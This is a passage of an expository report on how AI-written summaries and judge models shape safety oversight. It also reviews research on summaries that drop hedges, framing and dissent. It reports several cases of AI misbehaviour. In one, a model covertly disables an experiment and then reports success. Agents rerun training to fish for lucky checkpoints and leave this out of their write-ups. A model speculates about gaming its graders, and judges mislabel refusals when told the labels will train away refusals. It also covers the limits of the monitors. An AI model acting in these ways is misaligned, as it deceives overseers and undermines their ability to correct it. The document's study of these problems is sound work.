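Developers also use models to condense the results of safety tests. Much of the condensed material appears in a system card, the report of test findings that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes the main steps in this process.

Staff wrote 207 instructions, each asking a Claude-based auditor agent to investigate a behavior or try a line of attack. The auditor held a conversation with the model under test, often 32 turns long, and could invent software tools and their output, or go back and try a different approach. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, then scored the conversation from 1 to 10 on ten dimensions, including deception, self-preservation and bizarre behavior. The card shows each model's average over 414 conversations and how many conversations scored above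 5.

That chart shows the public an average of one model's opinions about conversations that another model staged. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores depend on its "largely-arbitrary choice of auditor instructions", though it thinks comparisons between models should still be informative. The warning is in the text, so someone who copies the chart into a presentation will probably leave it out.

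The judge produced text as well as numbers. Anthropic's *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) lists a "judge-written recap" among the audit materials, along with the prompts and transcripts. Anthropic gave these materials to METR, an outside evaluation group that reviewed the report. It didn't publish them, though it has released similar materials with Petri, its public auditing tool. METR could therefore compare a recap with its transcript, while other readers had to rely on Anthropic's account.

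The risk report concludes that Claude Opus 4 poses a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of sabotage that contributes to a catastrophe. It quotes findings from the system card, which in turn condense many evaluations. The changes to these quotations show that people who still have the evidence can restore caveats even late in a long series of summaries. The card had denied that Claude Opus 4 was acting on any goal that its developers couldn't readily observe. The risk report quotes this with "consistently" inserted in brackets before "acting", which weakens the claim. Other insertions note that scenarios were simulated, and footnotes explain which evaluations support which finding.

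Outside reviewers can help uncover misunderstandings among a developer's staff. Anthropic's staff had misunderstood one another about training that might have discouraged Claude from revealing harmful information in its written reasoning, which overseers use as evidence. According to Anthropic, the confusion became clear only when METR, an outside reviewer, asked questions.

### Models that review the evidence, and the report

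By 2026 this oversight had grown in scale. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8 describes an audit in which two auditor models each followed about 1,300 instructions, producing about 2,600 investigations of every model tested. Anthropic also sampled several hundred thousand transcripts to review the model's behavior during reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. Tools based on Claude Opus 4.7 summarized the transcripts and then rated each summary for surprising or concerning behavior. Several researchers read these summaries and related transcripts.

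The review's main finding was that in about one training episode in a thousand, Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about how to satisfy the program or model grading its work in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. Someone who read 100 transcripts at random would have had about a 90 percent chance of seeing no such case. Without AI-written summaries, people would often miss behavior this rare. But the ratings were based on the summaries, so if a summary left out something worrying, the rating could not reflect it, and researchers had less reason to open that transcript.

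Anthropic also used a model to check its own staff's writing. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the card's alignment section and access to many internal chat channels where staff had discussed the findings. Anthropic asked whether the draft misrepresented anything or left out important concerns, and published the answer. The model called the draft "broadly accurate and candid" and suggested three improvements. One was to acknowledge more clearly that no evaluation specifically tested for training-gaming, or behavior meant to influence or exploit the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements of this.

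This is a promising way to bring staff members' doubts to readers who would otherwise never hear of them. Anthropic calls it experimental, and it has limited value as independent assurance because the company chose the model, wrote the question and controlled what the reviewer could see, and the public can't read the chats. At first, Claude also found information about its review of an earlier system card and produced a very similar review, so Anthropic had to tell it to avoid such material. Readers of the published paragraph could not have known whether its judgment was new or reused. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 also has a section with Claude's review of the assessment.

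OpenAI uses models to examine model behavior after release. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes having reasoning models analyze real conversations, using people's responses to detect that a model did something wrong and to diagnose the failure. The diagnosis involves more interpretation than the detection, much as Hodoscope's second line does. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that a model built for long tasks failed during limited internal use in ways that earlier evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, then added monitoring of trajectories, the full sequences of actions that an agent takes, before restoring some access.

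### Accurate descriptions with wrong labels

Researchers can also use a judge's labels to count behaviors and still read the transcripts themselves. For *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) wrote fictional workplace scenarios, ran them with Petri and reviewed the transcripts by hand to choose their case studies. They ran a scenario 20 times per model and had GPT-5.5 sort the results into categories to estimate how often each behavior occurred. They put the transcripts online, so anyone can check a label. They had no reliable automated judge for one behavior, in which an agent gradually coached an employee to leak information, because each step seemed reasonable on its own. They described that behavior from the transcripts and gave no rate.

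In one of their cases, the agent wrote the summary itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment, secretly made a change that kept it from having any effect, and then reported that the run had completed successfully with no operational errors. The run had finished without errors, but the report omitted the change. The fictional project leader discovered it only by asking whether the summary had left out any local changes. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened covertly in 11 of the 20 runs, while ten of the other eleven models never did. The scenario was a simulation, and the researchers had searched for situations that would produce failures. Still, an agent's own status report is often the first summary an overseer sees, and a later summarizer that reads only that report will repeat its omissions.

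Lynch and colleagues also tested the judges on 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction, such as to help maintain a surveillance system, on ethical grounds. The judges had to decide whether the model had followed the instruction, and the correct label was "non-compliant". When the prompt said that transcripts with that label would be used to train future models not to refuse, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74 percent of calls. When the prompt reversed the consequence, Opus gave the wrong label in only 3 percent. The transcripts were the same, so the difference came from the stated use of the label.

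A stricter definition of the labels raised Claude Opus 4.8's share of correct answers to 92 percent. Under the original definition, GPT-5.5 had an error rate of 11 percent, far lower than Opus 4.8's. This doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is the better judge in general, because the transcripts concerned values that Claude models tend to defend. The prompts also specified a consequence that prompts in a real pipeline might not include.

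The same thing happened when an auditor ran a whole scenario and then wrote a report with a label at the end. With the first consequence in the instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 gave the wrong label in all ten runs. One of those reports described the refusal accurately and then labeled the model compliant. Someone who read the description could have caught the mistake, but it wouldn't show in a table of labels. This is one argument for a factual ledger, a condensed record of actions and outcomes without verdicts.

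### Where a person still sees the source record

People still read originals in all of these pipelines, though usually only a small selection. The table shows which originals they read and how they come to read them.

| Pipeline | Originals that a person reads | What leads the person to them |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of computer use | Cited interactions and a random sample | A usage summary that the reviewer finds suspicious |
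| Hodoscope | A few actions from an unusual cluster | A map built from two-line summaries |
| First week of internal coding with Claude Opus 4 | About 50 of 15,000 trajectories | A model's suspicion scores |
| Training review for Claude Opus 4.8 | Transcripts related to the summaries | AI-written summaries and ratings |
| Summer 2026 case studies | Transcripts that might show a failure | The researchers' own search |

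The coding example comes from the 2025 risk report. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reviewed more than 95 percent of the trajectories, and a researcher read the roughly 50 it ranked most suspicious, about one in 300. The researcher's viewer showed the transcripts with annotations by another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. So even a person who opens the source record may see a model's interpretation beside it.

In a pilot test described in the same report, the monitor caught half of the artificial examples of subtle attacks at a setting that raised false alarms on about 0.1 percent of real internal traffic. A person who reads only the records it flags would not see the other half. Anthropic describes its monitoring as incomplete and doesn't rely on any single measure.

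In the first four rows of the table, a model's output largely determines which originals a person opens. People are likely to check an alarming summary, and will probably find out if it is wrong. After a reassuring one, like the line about the log file, they usually look no further.

Some human review doesn't depend on AI-written summaries. Employees who use a new model in their daily work see what it does and report what bothers them. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, Anthropic asked staff to spend at least an hour exploring the models, and staff reported more than 100 issues. For Claude Opus 4.8, experts inspected hundreds or thousands of transcripts, sampled in various ways. Some pilot users' complaints didn't match the trends Anthropic had measured, but Anthropic still listed those complaints in the system card.

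The random sample in the computer-use pipeline is the closest thing to a routine check on the summarizer, but reviewers draw it only after a summary looks suspicious. If they also sampled interactions from users whose summaries raised no concerns, they could see how often those summaries miss a problem. The rarer the misses, the more interactions they would need to sample.

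## Do language models change how strong or how serious a claim sounds?

Reviewers who sampled the originals behind reassuring summaries could find problems the summaries miss. They could also check whether the summary keeps a "possibly" from the source record and whether a serious complaint still sounds serious. Researchers have mostly made this comparison with medical papers, hospital notes and news articles rather than with records about AI systems. The closest they have come to AI oversight is a recent test by the research group Epoch AI, in which AI agents wrote up their own experiments.

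### From the patients in a study to patients in general

Peters and Chin-Yee's *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) provides the most detailed evidence on certainty. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 2 to ChatGPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models summarized 200 abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and some also summarized 100 full medical articles.

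Peters and Chin-Yee coded the conclusions in every text as restricted or generalized. A restricted conclusion describes only what the researchers observed, as in "most patients who took the drug slept better". A generalized conclusion goes beyond this in at least one of three ways: it describes a whole category without a word such as "most" ("the drug improves sleep"), which linguists call a generic; it reports a past result in the present tense; or it turns a finding into advice ("doctors should consider the drug").

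One of their examples concerns dulaglutide, a diabetes drug. The original abstract reported that, over 26 weeks, either of two weekly doses controlled blood sugar better than a placebo in young people with type 2 diabetes. The summary by LLaMA 3.3 70B described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, so a reader can no longer tell how much evidence supports "safe".

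Across all the summaries of abstracts, the odds of a generalized conclusion were about twice as high as in the abstracts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. Since 54 percent of the abstracts already contained a generalized conclusion, doubling the odds would bring the figure to about 70 percent.

Individual models differed widely from the average. When Peters and Chin-Yee simply asked for summaries of 100 medical abstracts, LLaMA 3.3 70B broadened the conclusions of 71 and narrowed those of 2. ChatGPT-4o broadened 48 and narrowed 3. Claude 2, in summaries of all 200 abstracts, broadened 10 and narrowed 13, which looks like ordinary error rather than a consistent bias in one direction.

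These counts measure departures from the source, not false statements, and some of the departures are slight. One abstract reported that weight-loss surgery "was associated" with less cancer. In DeepSeek's summary, the study concluded that surgery "is associated" with less cancer, which Peters and Chin-Yee counted as an overgeneralization. Few readers would act differently because of that change in tense, whereas the dulaglutide summary could plausibly change what a doctor prescribes.

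When the prompt told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, the odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly double those under the plain request. With DeepSeek, summaries with generalized conclusions outnumbered such abstracts by 26 in 100 under the plain prompt and by 67 under the accuracy prompt. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference fell from 11 to 4. Peters and Chin-Yee compare the overall result to people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant once told not to, but they didn't test that explanation. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 0.7 to 0 cut the odds of a generalized conclusion by 76 percent.

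They also compared AI summaries with human ones from *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new research for other experts. The human summaries were not significantly more likely than the original articles to contain generalized conclusions. The odds of a generalized conclusion were nearly five times as high in AI summaries of the same articles as in the human ones. The comparison included only GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek, although the ratio gets quoted as if it applied to AI in general. It left out the Claude models, which had stayed closest to the abstracts.

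### Has the effect shrunk in newer models?

The closest comparable study of models from 2026 tests a harder task, writing long research reports from many sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) call a conclusion smoothed if it draws on several pieces of evidence and has some support among them, but is stronger or broader than the evidence as a whole warrants. In one extreme case, a model wrote in its report that a technique "fundamentally resolves" a problem that the cited evidence showed it could only reduce.

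Singha Roy and her co-authors start by extracting a report's main conclusions. For each conclusion, one AI agent searches the cited documents for support and another searches for limits and contradictions. A model groups this evidence by topic, and a judge model scores the conclusion from 1 (faithful) to 5 (fundamentally misleading). They treat a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading.

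Across four sets of questions, 23 to 32 percent of the conclusions written by two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 3 or more. The range was 45 to 60 percent for Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93 percent for Gemini Deep Research, which wrote the longest reports. These figures may be somewhat high, because a person who rescored a sample agreed with only 62 percent of the judge's scores of 3 or more.

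The two studies use different tasks and measures, so comparing them can't show whether the tendency to overstate has shrunk, though it clearly hasn't gone away. Developers also rank differently depending on the task. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended Claude for summarizing science, but the Claude models overstated more than OpenAI's when writing research reports. An overseer therefore can't choose a summarizer by its developer's reputation for caution.

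ChatGPT-5, released in 2025, still favored plain, unhedged statements. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked people and models how best to report a statistically significant finding of medium size. ChatGPT-5 most often chose the bare generic "XYZ is an effective treatment", in 52 percent of its answers, compared with 6 percent of people. Most people preferred "This study suggests that XYZ is an effective treatment", and so did DeepSeek. ChatGPT-5 wrote in one answer that hedging "can dilute the message". This suggests that some models drop hedges because the result looks like better writing, although the task was to choose between four wordings, not to write a summary.

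Medical records offer a more direct test, because their hedges guide treatment. "Possible pneumonia" may call for another scan, while "pneumonia" may call for antibiotics. In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) marked 9,184 expressions of certainty and doubt in 1,200 clinical documents, then had three models write handover summaries for clinicians and plain-language versions for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned about two in five of the marked statements into definite ones. Telling the models to preserve hedges didn't fully prevent this.

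Du and colleagues describe the pattern as a systematic bias toward certainty rather than random noise. The exact rates are uncertain because a rule-based program marked the expressions, and two of the researchers judged it correct in about 82 percent of the cases they checked. The models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) were also relatively small and cheap, the kind a company with millions of records to condense might well choose.

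### Words for probability

A model can change a claim's strength by dropping a hedge or by choosing the wrong one. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026) tested whether nine models could match words to numbers. They gave each model 100 probability estimates for events such as a flood or a severe drug reaction. For each estimate, the model had to pick one of seven phrases for how likely the event was, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how certain the prediction was.

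A prediction that something is unlikely can be well supported or shaky. In one of their settings, the estimates peak at 25 percent and mostly lie between about 14 and 38 percent. In another, they also peak at 25 percent but mostly lie between 22 and 28 percent. The two cases should get the same word for likelihood but different words for certainty.

The researchers gave each model every case ten times, so they could measure consistency (whether it chose the same phrase again) separately from calibration (whether stronger phrases went with higher numbers). Both scores run from 0 to 1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.0 for consistency and 0.96 for calibration on likelihood, but only 0.37 for calibration on certainty. Like the other models, it mostly used middling phrases such as "somewhat certain", whatever the spread of the estimates. Using a different measure of spread raised its certainty score to 0.57,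 still far below its likelihood score. Giving the models the exact figures, so that they didn't have to work them out, didn't improve their results.

All nine models overstated likelihood on average, compared with the probabilities that experts attach to the same phrases. GPT-5.4's average error was one percentage point, which hardly matters, but its trouble with certainty matters more to an overseer. "Concealment is unlikely" deserves more confidence after a full investigation than after a glance at a transcript, and the study gives little reason to trust a model's choice of words to convey that difference. However, the study used made-up predictions and fixed lists of phrases, and a model writing freely could simply state what the reviewers had checked.

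### Framing and tone

A summary can keep every hedge and still change how serious an event seems through framing, the selective emphasis that shapes how readers understand an event. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) measured framing in 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC news articles by 27 mostly older systems. One article was about a study of meat sold in South Africa. According to the human-written summary, burgers and sausages there had contained donkey, water buffalo and goat. One system's summary began with the claim that the country "has been hit by a growing scandal".

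Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. To check the votes, a linguistics expert labeled 320 of the summaries and settled doubtful cases with a second expert. Cohen's kappa between the expert labels and the models' votes was 0.616, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This doesn't measure how often two experts working separately would agree on what counts as framing.

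The experts accepted 77.8 percent of the models' "framed" labels, and judged 16.3 percent of the "not framed" summaries to be framed after all. Pastorino and Moosavi used those two figures to correct the totals:

> framing rate = 0.778 × share labeled "framed" + 0.163 × share labeled "not framed"

After this correction, the human-written summaries had framing rates of about 53 percent for political news and 31 percent for health and science. Nearly all the larger models exceeded the human rate for politics, and many exceeded it for health and science. The correction was based only on machine-written summaries, so if the voting models make different mistakes on journalists' prose, the true gap between people and machines could be larger or smaller than these rates indicate.

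A summary's framing can also make a text milder. Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, had four small or older models summarize 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews. Another model classified each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The label changed in 21.86 percent of cases, but rarely from positive to negative or the reverse. In the product reviews, most changes were to neutral, usually from positive. In the interviews, many neutral originals became negative, and a somewhat larger number of negative originals became neutral.

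The same study looked for uneven coverage by splitting each source into thirds and measuring how closely the summary resembled each third. In 5.94 percent of cases, the summary was clearly closer to the beginning than to the middle. This is a crude sign of omission, because a good summary may resemble the beginning simply because the subject is introduced there. Missing the middle would matter in a long agent transcript if the worrying command came halfway through.

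For a post on the blog The Scholarly Kitchen, Frankowska-Takhari, an accessibility specialist at the publisher Springer Nature, pasted published interviews with disabled academics into Microsoft Copilot and asked for the key themes. One person had said, "I was kicked out of my doctoral program when I was diagnosed with schizophrenia." In Copilot's synthesis, this became "identity disruption and emotional strain". The milder wording describes how the person felt and omits that the university expelled them.

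Her comparison illustrates the change but doesn't measure it, because she chose three pairs of quotations from one short exercise, and a request for themes invites general language. But the change she describes would be serious in an incident report. A user's complaint that a chatbot "told me to stop taking my medication" could become "concerns about health-related guidance", and checking the summary for false statements would not catch the change.

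Certainty and seriousness can therefore move in opposite directions. In the invented log-file example, "benign error" sounds more certain than what the reviewers wrote and less serious than what one of them feared, and both changes make it easier to close the case.

### When models report on their own work

An AI agent that writes up its own results has the evidence in front of it, so its omissions are less likely to be due to missing information. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Owen and Bye describe Epoch AI's test of whether agents could invent a training method as good as one from a recent human paper. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each received 3,000 hours of computing time on AI chips. Sol's method achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

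Their write-ups gave a better impression. Both agents had rerun nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. If chance typically moves a score by 2 points from run to run, the best of ten identical runs will score about 3 points above the average, even though nothing has improved. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model with higher scores. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some of the results, and Sol's didn't mention them at all.

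In both write-ups, the agents also explained their methods in detail, though the methods did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work they had drawn on. Owen and Bye said the write-ups "weren't directly untrue". The newer GPT-6 Astra scored higher by partly rebuilding the human method, which it had apparently memorized in training. It didn't mention this in its write-up either.

This was one research task with a handful of agents, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the cause was cheating, confusion or incoherence. It is still the closest evidence in this area to AI oversight, because the people judging the agents' work were reading the agents' accounts of it. They found the problem by checking the transcripts and results.

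### Don't people do the same?

Human authors often overstate their findings before a model summarizes them. More than half of the abstracts Peters and Chin-Yee studied already contained generalized conclusions. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly papers stated their main result. Outside the social sciences and humanities, the claims tended to be stronger in the abstract than in the discussion section. A faithful summary of an exaggerated abstract will repeat the exaggeration.

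Human summaries have other flaws too. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) cites earlier studies in which people preferred AI summaries to human ones and the AI summaries contained fewer hallucinations. A tired employee condensing the ten log-file reviews might also have written "benign error". The experts at *NEJM Journal Watch* show that people can avoid broadening claims, but few companies have such writers for their incident reports.

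So the objection is right about individual summaries but weaker for a whole pipeline. When twenty employees write summaries, their habits differ, and a manager who reads all of their summaries may notice that one employee never reports doubt. A company that uses one model for every summary gets the same habit in all of them and has no other summaries to compare them with.

A second objection is that better instructions can solve the problem, and the evidence for this is fairly encouraging. Singha Roy and colleagues found that their research agents relied mostly on search snippets instead of reading their sources. Luna opened 19 percent of the documents it cited, and Sonnet 5 opened 2 percent. The researchers then supplied the full documents, added instructions to match each claim to its evidence, or did both.

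| Share of conclusions scoring 3 or more | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 29% | 61% |
| Web search and instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Doing both removed more than half of the overstated conclusions without making the reports less informative. It may also be possible to preserve tone. Liscio, Lorandi and Murukannaiah (2025), in *News is More than a Collection of Facts*, found that a method designed to keep journalists' morally charged words preserved more of them without lowering the overall quality of the summaries.

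The accuracy prompt that backfired in 2025 asked models in general terms to avoid mistakes. A model can follow that prompt and still write "the drug is effective" if nobody has told it that dropping "over 26 weeks" is a mistake. Instructions about hedges and scope are more promising, but the summarizer also needs the evidence. The first summarizer in an oversight pipeline usually has the full record. A model that summarizes other summaries doesn't, so no instruction will help it restore a "possibly" that an earlier step removed.

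### Why errors in one direction do more damage

Random errors partly cancel out when someone looks at many cases. Suppose a safety team rates how harmless each of *n* incidents seems, on a scale from 0 to 100, after reading only the summaries. Each rating is off by a random amount, typically σ points, and all of them are too high by the same *b* points. The typical error in the team's average is then

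> √(*b*² + σ²/*n*)

With 400 incidents and σ = 10, the random error in the average shrinks to half a point. If *b* is 5, the average is still about 5 points too reassuring, and adding another thousand summaries won't correct it.

A bias toward certainty also builds up when one model summarizes another's output. If each step turned two in five of the remaining hedged claims into definite ones, roughly the rate Du and colleagues found in clinical text, and never added a hedge, then of 100 hedged claims, 60 would still be hedged after the first step, 36 after the second and about 22 after the third. If the steps added hedges as often as they dropped them, many individual claims would be stated with the wrong degree of certainty, but the executive would still see roughly the right number of uncertain cases.

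Errors that all point the same way are also harder to notice. When two summarizers make random mistakes, their summaries will often contradict each other, which gives an overseer a reason to check the source record. The overseer gets no such warning when both summarizers drop hedges, because the summaries agree and so seem to confirm each other.

Overstating certainty can exaggerate an alarm as easily as a reassurance. But overseers check alarms more often than reassurances, so even a summarizer that exaggerated both equally could leave an organization too optimistic.

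Random errors can still do harm, even if they average out across many summaries. A single error can mislead someone deciding about one deleted log file, or may remove the only suspicion that was recorded. A consistent bias can be easier to handle, because a team that knows its size can correct for it. But the size varies with the model, the task and the prompt, so the team would have to measure it on its own records, and again whenever it changed the model or the instructions.

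## Does disagreement survive when a model summarizes human feedback?

Lost dissent is harder to allow for than lost hedging. A company that knows how often its summarizer drops "possibly" can allow for that when it looks at averages. But if it learns that 3 summaries in 100 omit an objection, it still doesn't know which 3 or what the objections were. Most research on this problem uses policy opinions or product and film reviews. Studies of people's ratings of AI answers mainly look at how training turns the ratings into scores, not how a model summarizes them in prose.

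### Why rare views drop out

Suppose 300 people each write 50 words about a chatbot's new behavior. That makes 15,000 words, so a 300-word summary has room for one word per person. The summarizer has to merge similar comments. A comment unlike any other needs its own sentence, which takes space from a point that dozens of people made.

Rare views are also at a disadvantage because few people repeat them. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, note that many summarizing systems favor the majority because they treat frequent points as important. This is often sensible. If 200 of 300 users complain that the chatbot flatters them, the summary should probably start there. But an overseer may be looking for a fault that only one user in a thousand has encountered.

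Fluency is a third pressure to leave out disagreement, because a paragraph reads more smoothly when everything in it agrees. "Users found the chatbot warm and supportive" is a smoother sentence than one that also mentions the eleven users who found it manipulative. Aghaebe and her co-authors argue that when sources contradict each other, any coherence in the summary comes from the summarizer.

One test used film reviews, where critics openly disagreed about some aspect of roughly 40 percent of the films. GPT-5 and one mid-sized Qwen model summarized the disagreement reasonably well, while smaller or differently trained models did much worse. Summaries can therefore preserve dissent, but a company that switches to a cheaper summarizer may start losing it without noticing. Results were more consistent when a separate program combined the critics' opinions first and the language model only put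 the result into words.

### What DeliberationBank measured

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tests the problem on a larger scale with a dataset called DeliberationBank. The researchers wrote ten questions, such as whether the government should provide basic health insurance for everyone and how people would change tipping. For each question, 300 Americans wrote an opinion, for a total of 3,000. Five language models wrote 750 summaries of batches of these opinions, which varied in size.

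Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion on one question and judged a summary of other people's. They rated it from 1 to 5 for how well it represented their perspective, how informative and neutral it was, and whether they would want policymakers to use it. The researchers used these ratings to train a small judge model, which then scored summaries by 18 language models against the individual opinions. The results on minorities are therefore the judge model's predictions of how people would rate the summaries.

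The judge's scores run from 0 to 1, and a difference of 0.125 equals one point on the original five-point scale. GPT-5-mini had the highest overall score, 0.622 (about 4.0 out of 5), and the tiny Qwen3-0.6B had the lowest, 0.550 (about 3.4 out of 5).

To study minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions, one about the Trump administration's tariffs and one about how AI had changed people's lives. They defined a minority in two ways. The first definition covered people who thought their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The second covered people whose texts were least similar in meaning to even the closest other texts, as measured by a program. The table shows how much lower the minority's opinions scored on how well they were represented.

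| Who counts as the minority | Tariffs | AI in people's lives |
|---|---|---|
| People who think most Americans disagree with them | up to 0.08 | about 0.02 |
| People whose text is unlike the others | 0.03 | 0.04 |

The largest gap is about two-thirds of a point on the five-point scale. Applying the text-based definition to all ten questions gave an average gap of 0.036, or just under a third of a point. Randomly chosen groups of the same size showed a gap of about 0.001, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

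However, a gap of 0.04 could mean that the summaries blur every minority opinion slightly, or that they cover most minority opinions just as well as other opinions but omit about one in ten entirely. The second would be far worse for an overseer.

The groups picked out by the two definitions also overlapped by less than ten percent. One person who felt outnumbered had written that the effect of tariffs was uncertain and more data was needed, a view many others shared. One of the unusual texts came from someone who uses AI to help ferment kombucha. A summary for policymakers can reasonably omit that detail, so part of the gap reflects sensible shortening. Neither definition covers what made the tenth reviewer's comment on the log file important, which was a rare conclusion with serious consequences if true.

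The order of the opinions made no clear difference. The researchers tested GPT-5-mini and Qwen3-30B on lists of 500 and 1,000 opinions and, according to the appendix, found no consistent trend from the start of a list to its end. The study's introduction nevertheless lists "order bias" among the weaknesses it found, and *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites the study for that finding. When comments are short and separate, an objection near the end of the list is apparently no more likely to be lost in the summary than one near the start.

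Average quality stopped improving once a model had about 100 opinions to work from, so a company with 1,000 comments might summarize a random 100 of them to save money. A view expressed in only five of the 1,000 comments would be missing from that sample about 59 percent of the time, no matter how well the model summarized it.

All of these texts are policy opinions or personal experiences. Nobody rated an AI system's behavior or had to decide what to do about the system.

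### Models that check the summaries

The same researchers gave language models the rating instructions that people had received and compared the two sets of ratings. The correlation was at most 0.4 for each of the four qualities, so the models' ratings accounted for no more than 16 percent of the variation in people's ratings.

The figure probably makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Only one person gave each rating, and two people may well disagree about the same summary, so even an ideal judge would fall short of 1. The small judge model the researchers trained on these ratings reached only about 0.48. The general-purpose models also date from 2025 or earlier.

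Still, many companies would like one model to write the summaries and another to check them. If the checker's judgments about whether a summary represents people don't match their own, it can approve a summary they would reject. Fox and colleagues found a related weakness in models that checked clinical notes. The models were barely better than chance at detecting a missing fact.

An overseer could ask a narrower question than whether a summary is representative. Dissent recall is the share of dissenting judgments in the source records that a reader can still find in the summary:

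> dissent recall = dissenting judgments a reader can find in the summary ÷ dissenting judgments in the source records

In the log-file example, one reviewer was unsure and one suspected concealment. The summary "reviewers judged the deletion a benign error" omits both views, so its dissent recall is 0 out of 2. "Most reviewers called it an error" also scores 0, because the reader can tell that somebody disagreed but not what they believed. "Eight of ten reviewers called it an error; one suspected concealment" scores 1 out of 2, because the reader can't tell what the remaining reviewer thought.

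Someone has to read the source records to calculate this measure, so it suits a sample of cases better than daily use. It also counts every dissenting judgment equally. A summary that keeps 19 complaints about a chatbot's tone and drops one about encouraging self-harm scores 95 percent, so a safety team would want a separate figure for serious objections. And high recall doesn't guarantee balance, because a summary could devote half its length to the one suspicious reviewer and still score well.

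### Adding up ratings is a judgment too

Averaging the ratings can hide disagreement, though a team that distrusts prose may prefer it to a written summary. An answer that all ten reviewers rate 3 out of 5 is probably mediocre, but it has the same average as an answer that five rate 5 and five rate 1, possibly because they considered it dangerous.

Rankings raise the same difficulty. Suppose 100 people rank three chatbot answers. Sixty of them prefer A to B and B to C, and the other forty prefer B to C and C to A. A majority of 60 to 40 prefers A to B. The Borda count, a voting rule that here gives 2 points for first place, 1 for second and 0 for third, produces a different winner:

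- A: 60 × 2 + 40 × 0 = 120
- B: 60 × 1 + 40 × 2 = 140
- C: 60 × 0 + 40 × 1 = 40

Both results are calculated correctly. They differ because the Borda count takes into account how far down the forty people placed A, and majority rule does not. Under the Borda count, answer C also affects the result, although nobody ranks it first. Without C, A would beat B by 60 points to 40. Whoever decides which answers people compare can therefore change which one wins.

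AI developers make a choice like this when they train chatbots, often without realizing it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a program called a reward model learns to give higher scores to the ones they prefer, and the developer trains the chatbot to earn high scores. The usual method assumes that each answer *a* has one underlying value *u*(*a*), the same for everyone, and that

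> probability that people prefer *a* to *b* = e^*u*(*a*) / (e^*u*(*a*) + e^*u*(*b*))

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when people want different things, the reward model's learned scores rank answers by Borda count, which they define as an answer's average chance of beating the others. Suppose answer A beats B and C 60 percent of the time each, and B always beats C. A averages 60 percent and B averages 70 percent (40 percent against A and 100 percent against C), so the reward model scores B highest.

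The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs chosen evenly at random and a program flexible enough to learn any set of scores. Real training only approximates these conditions, so actual scores may differ from a Borda count. But the developer has still adopted some rule for combining conflicting judgments, whether or not anyone discussed it.

The Borda count favored the smaller group in that example, but it can also favor the larger one. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises high-school students on paying for college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose 80 percent of users lose 1 unit of value from a paragraph about the grant and 20 percent gain 10. On average, the paragraph is worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2 units, but four out of five comparisons go against it, and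 the chatbot learns to leave it out. The comparisons show which answer each person prefers but not how strongly. The researchers proved that, in general, no method can recover the average value from such comparisons alone.

Raters can also exploit the rule. If the sixty people who like A pretended to prefer C to B, B would fall to 80 points and A would win with 120.

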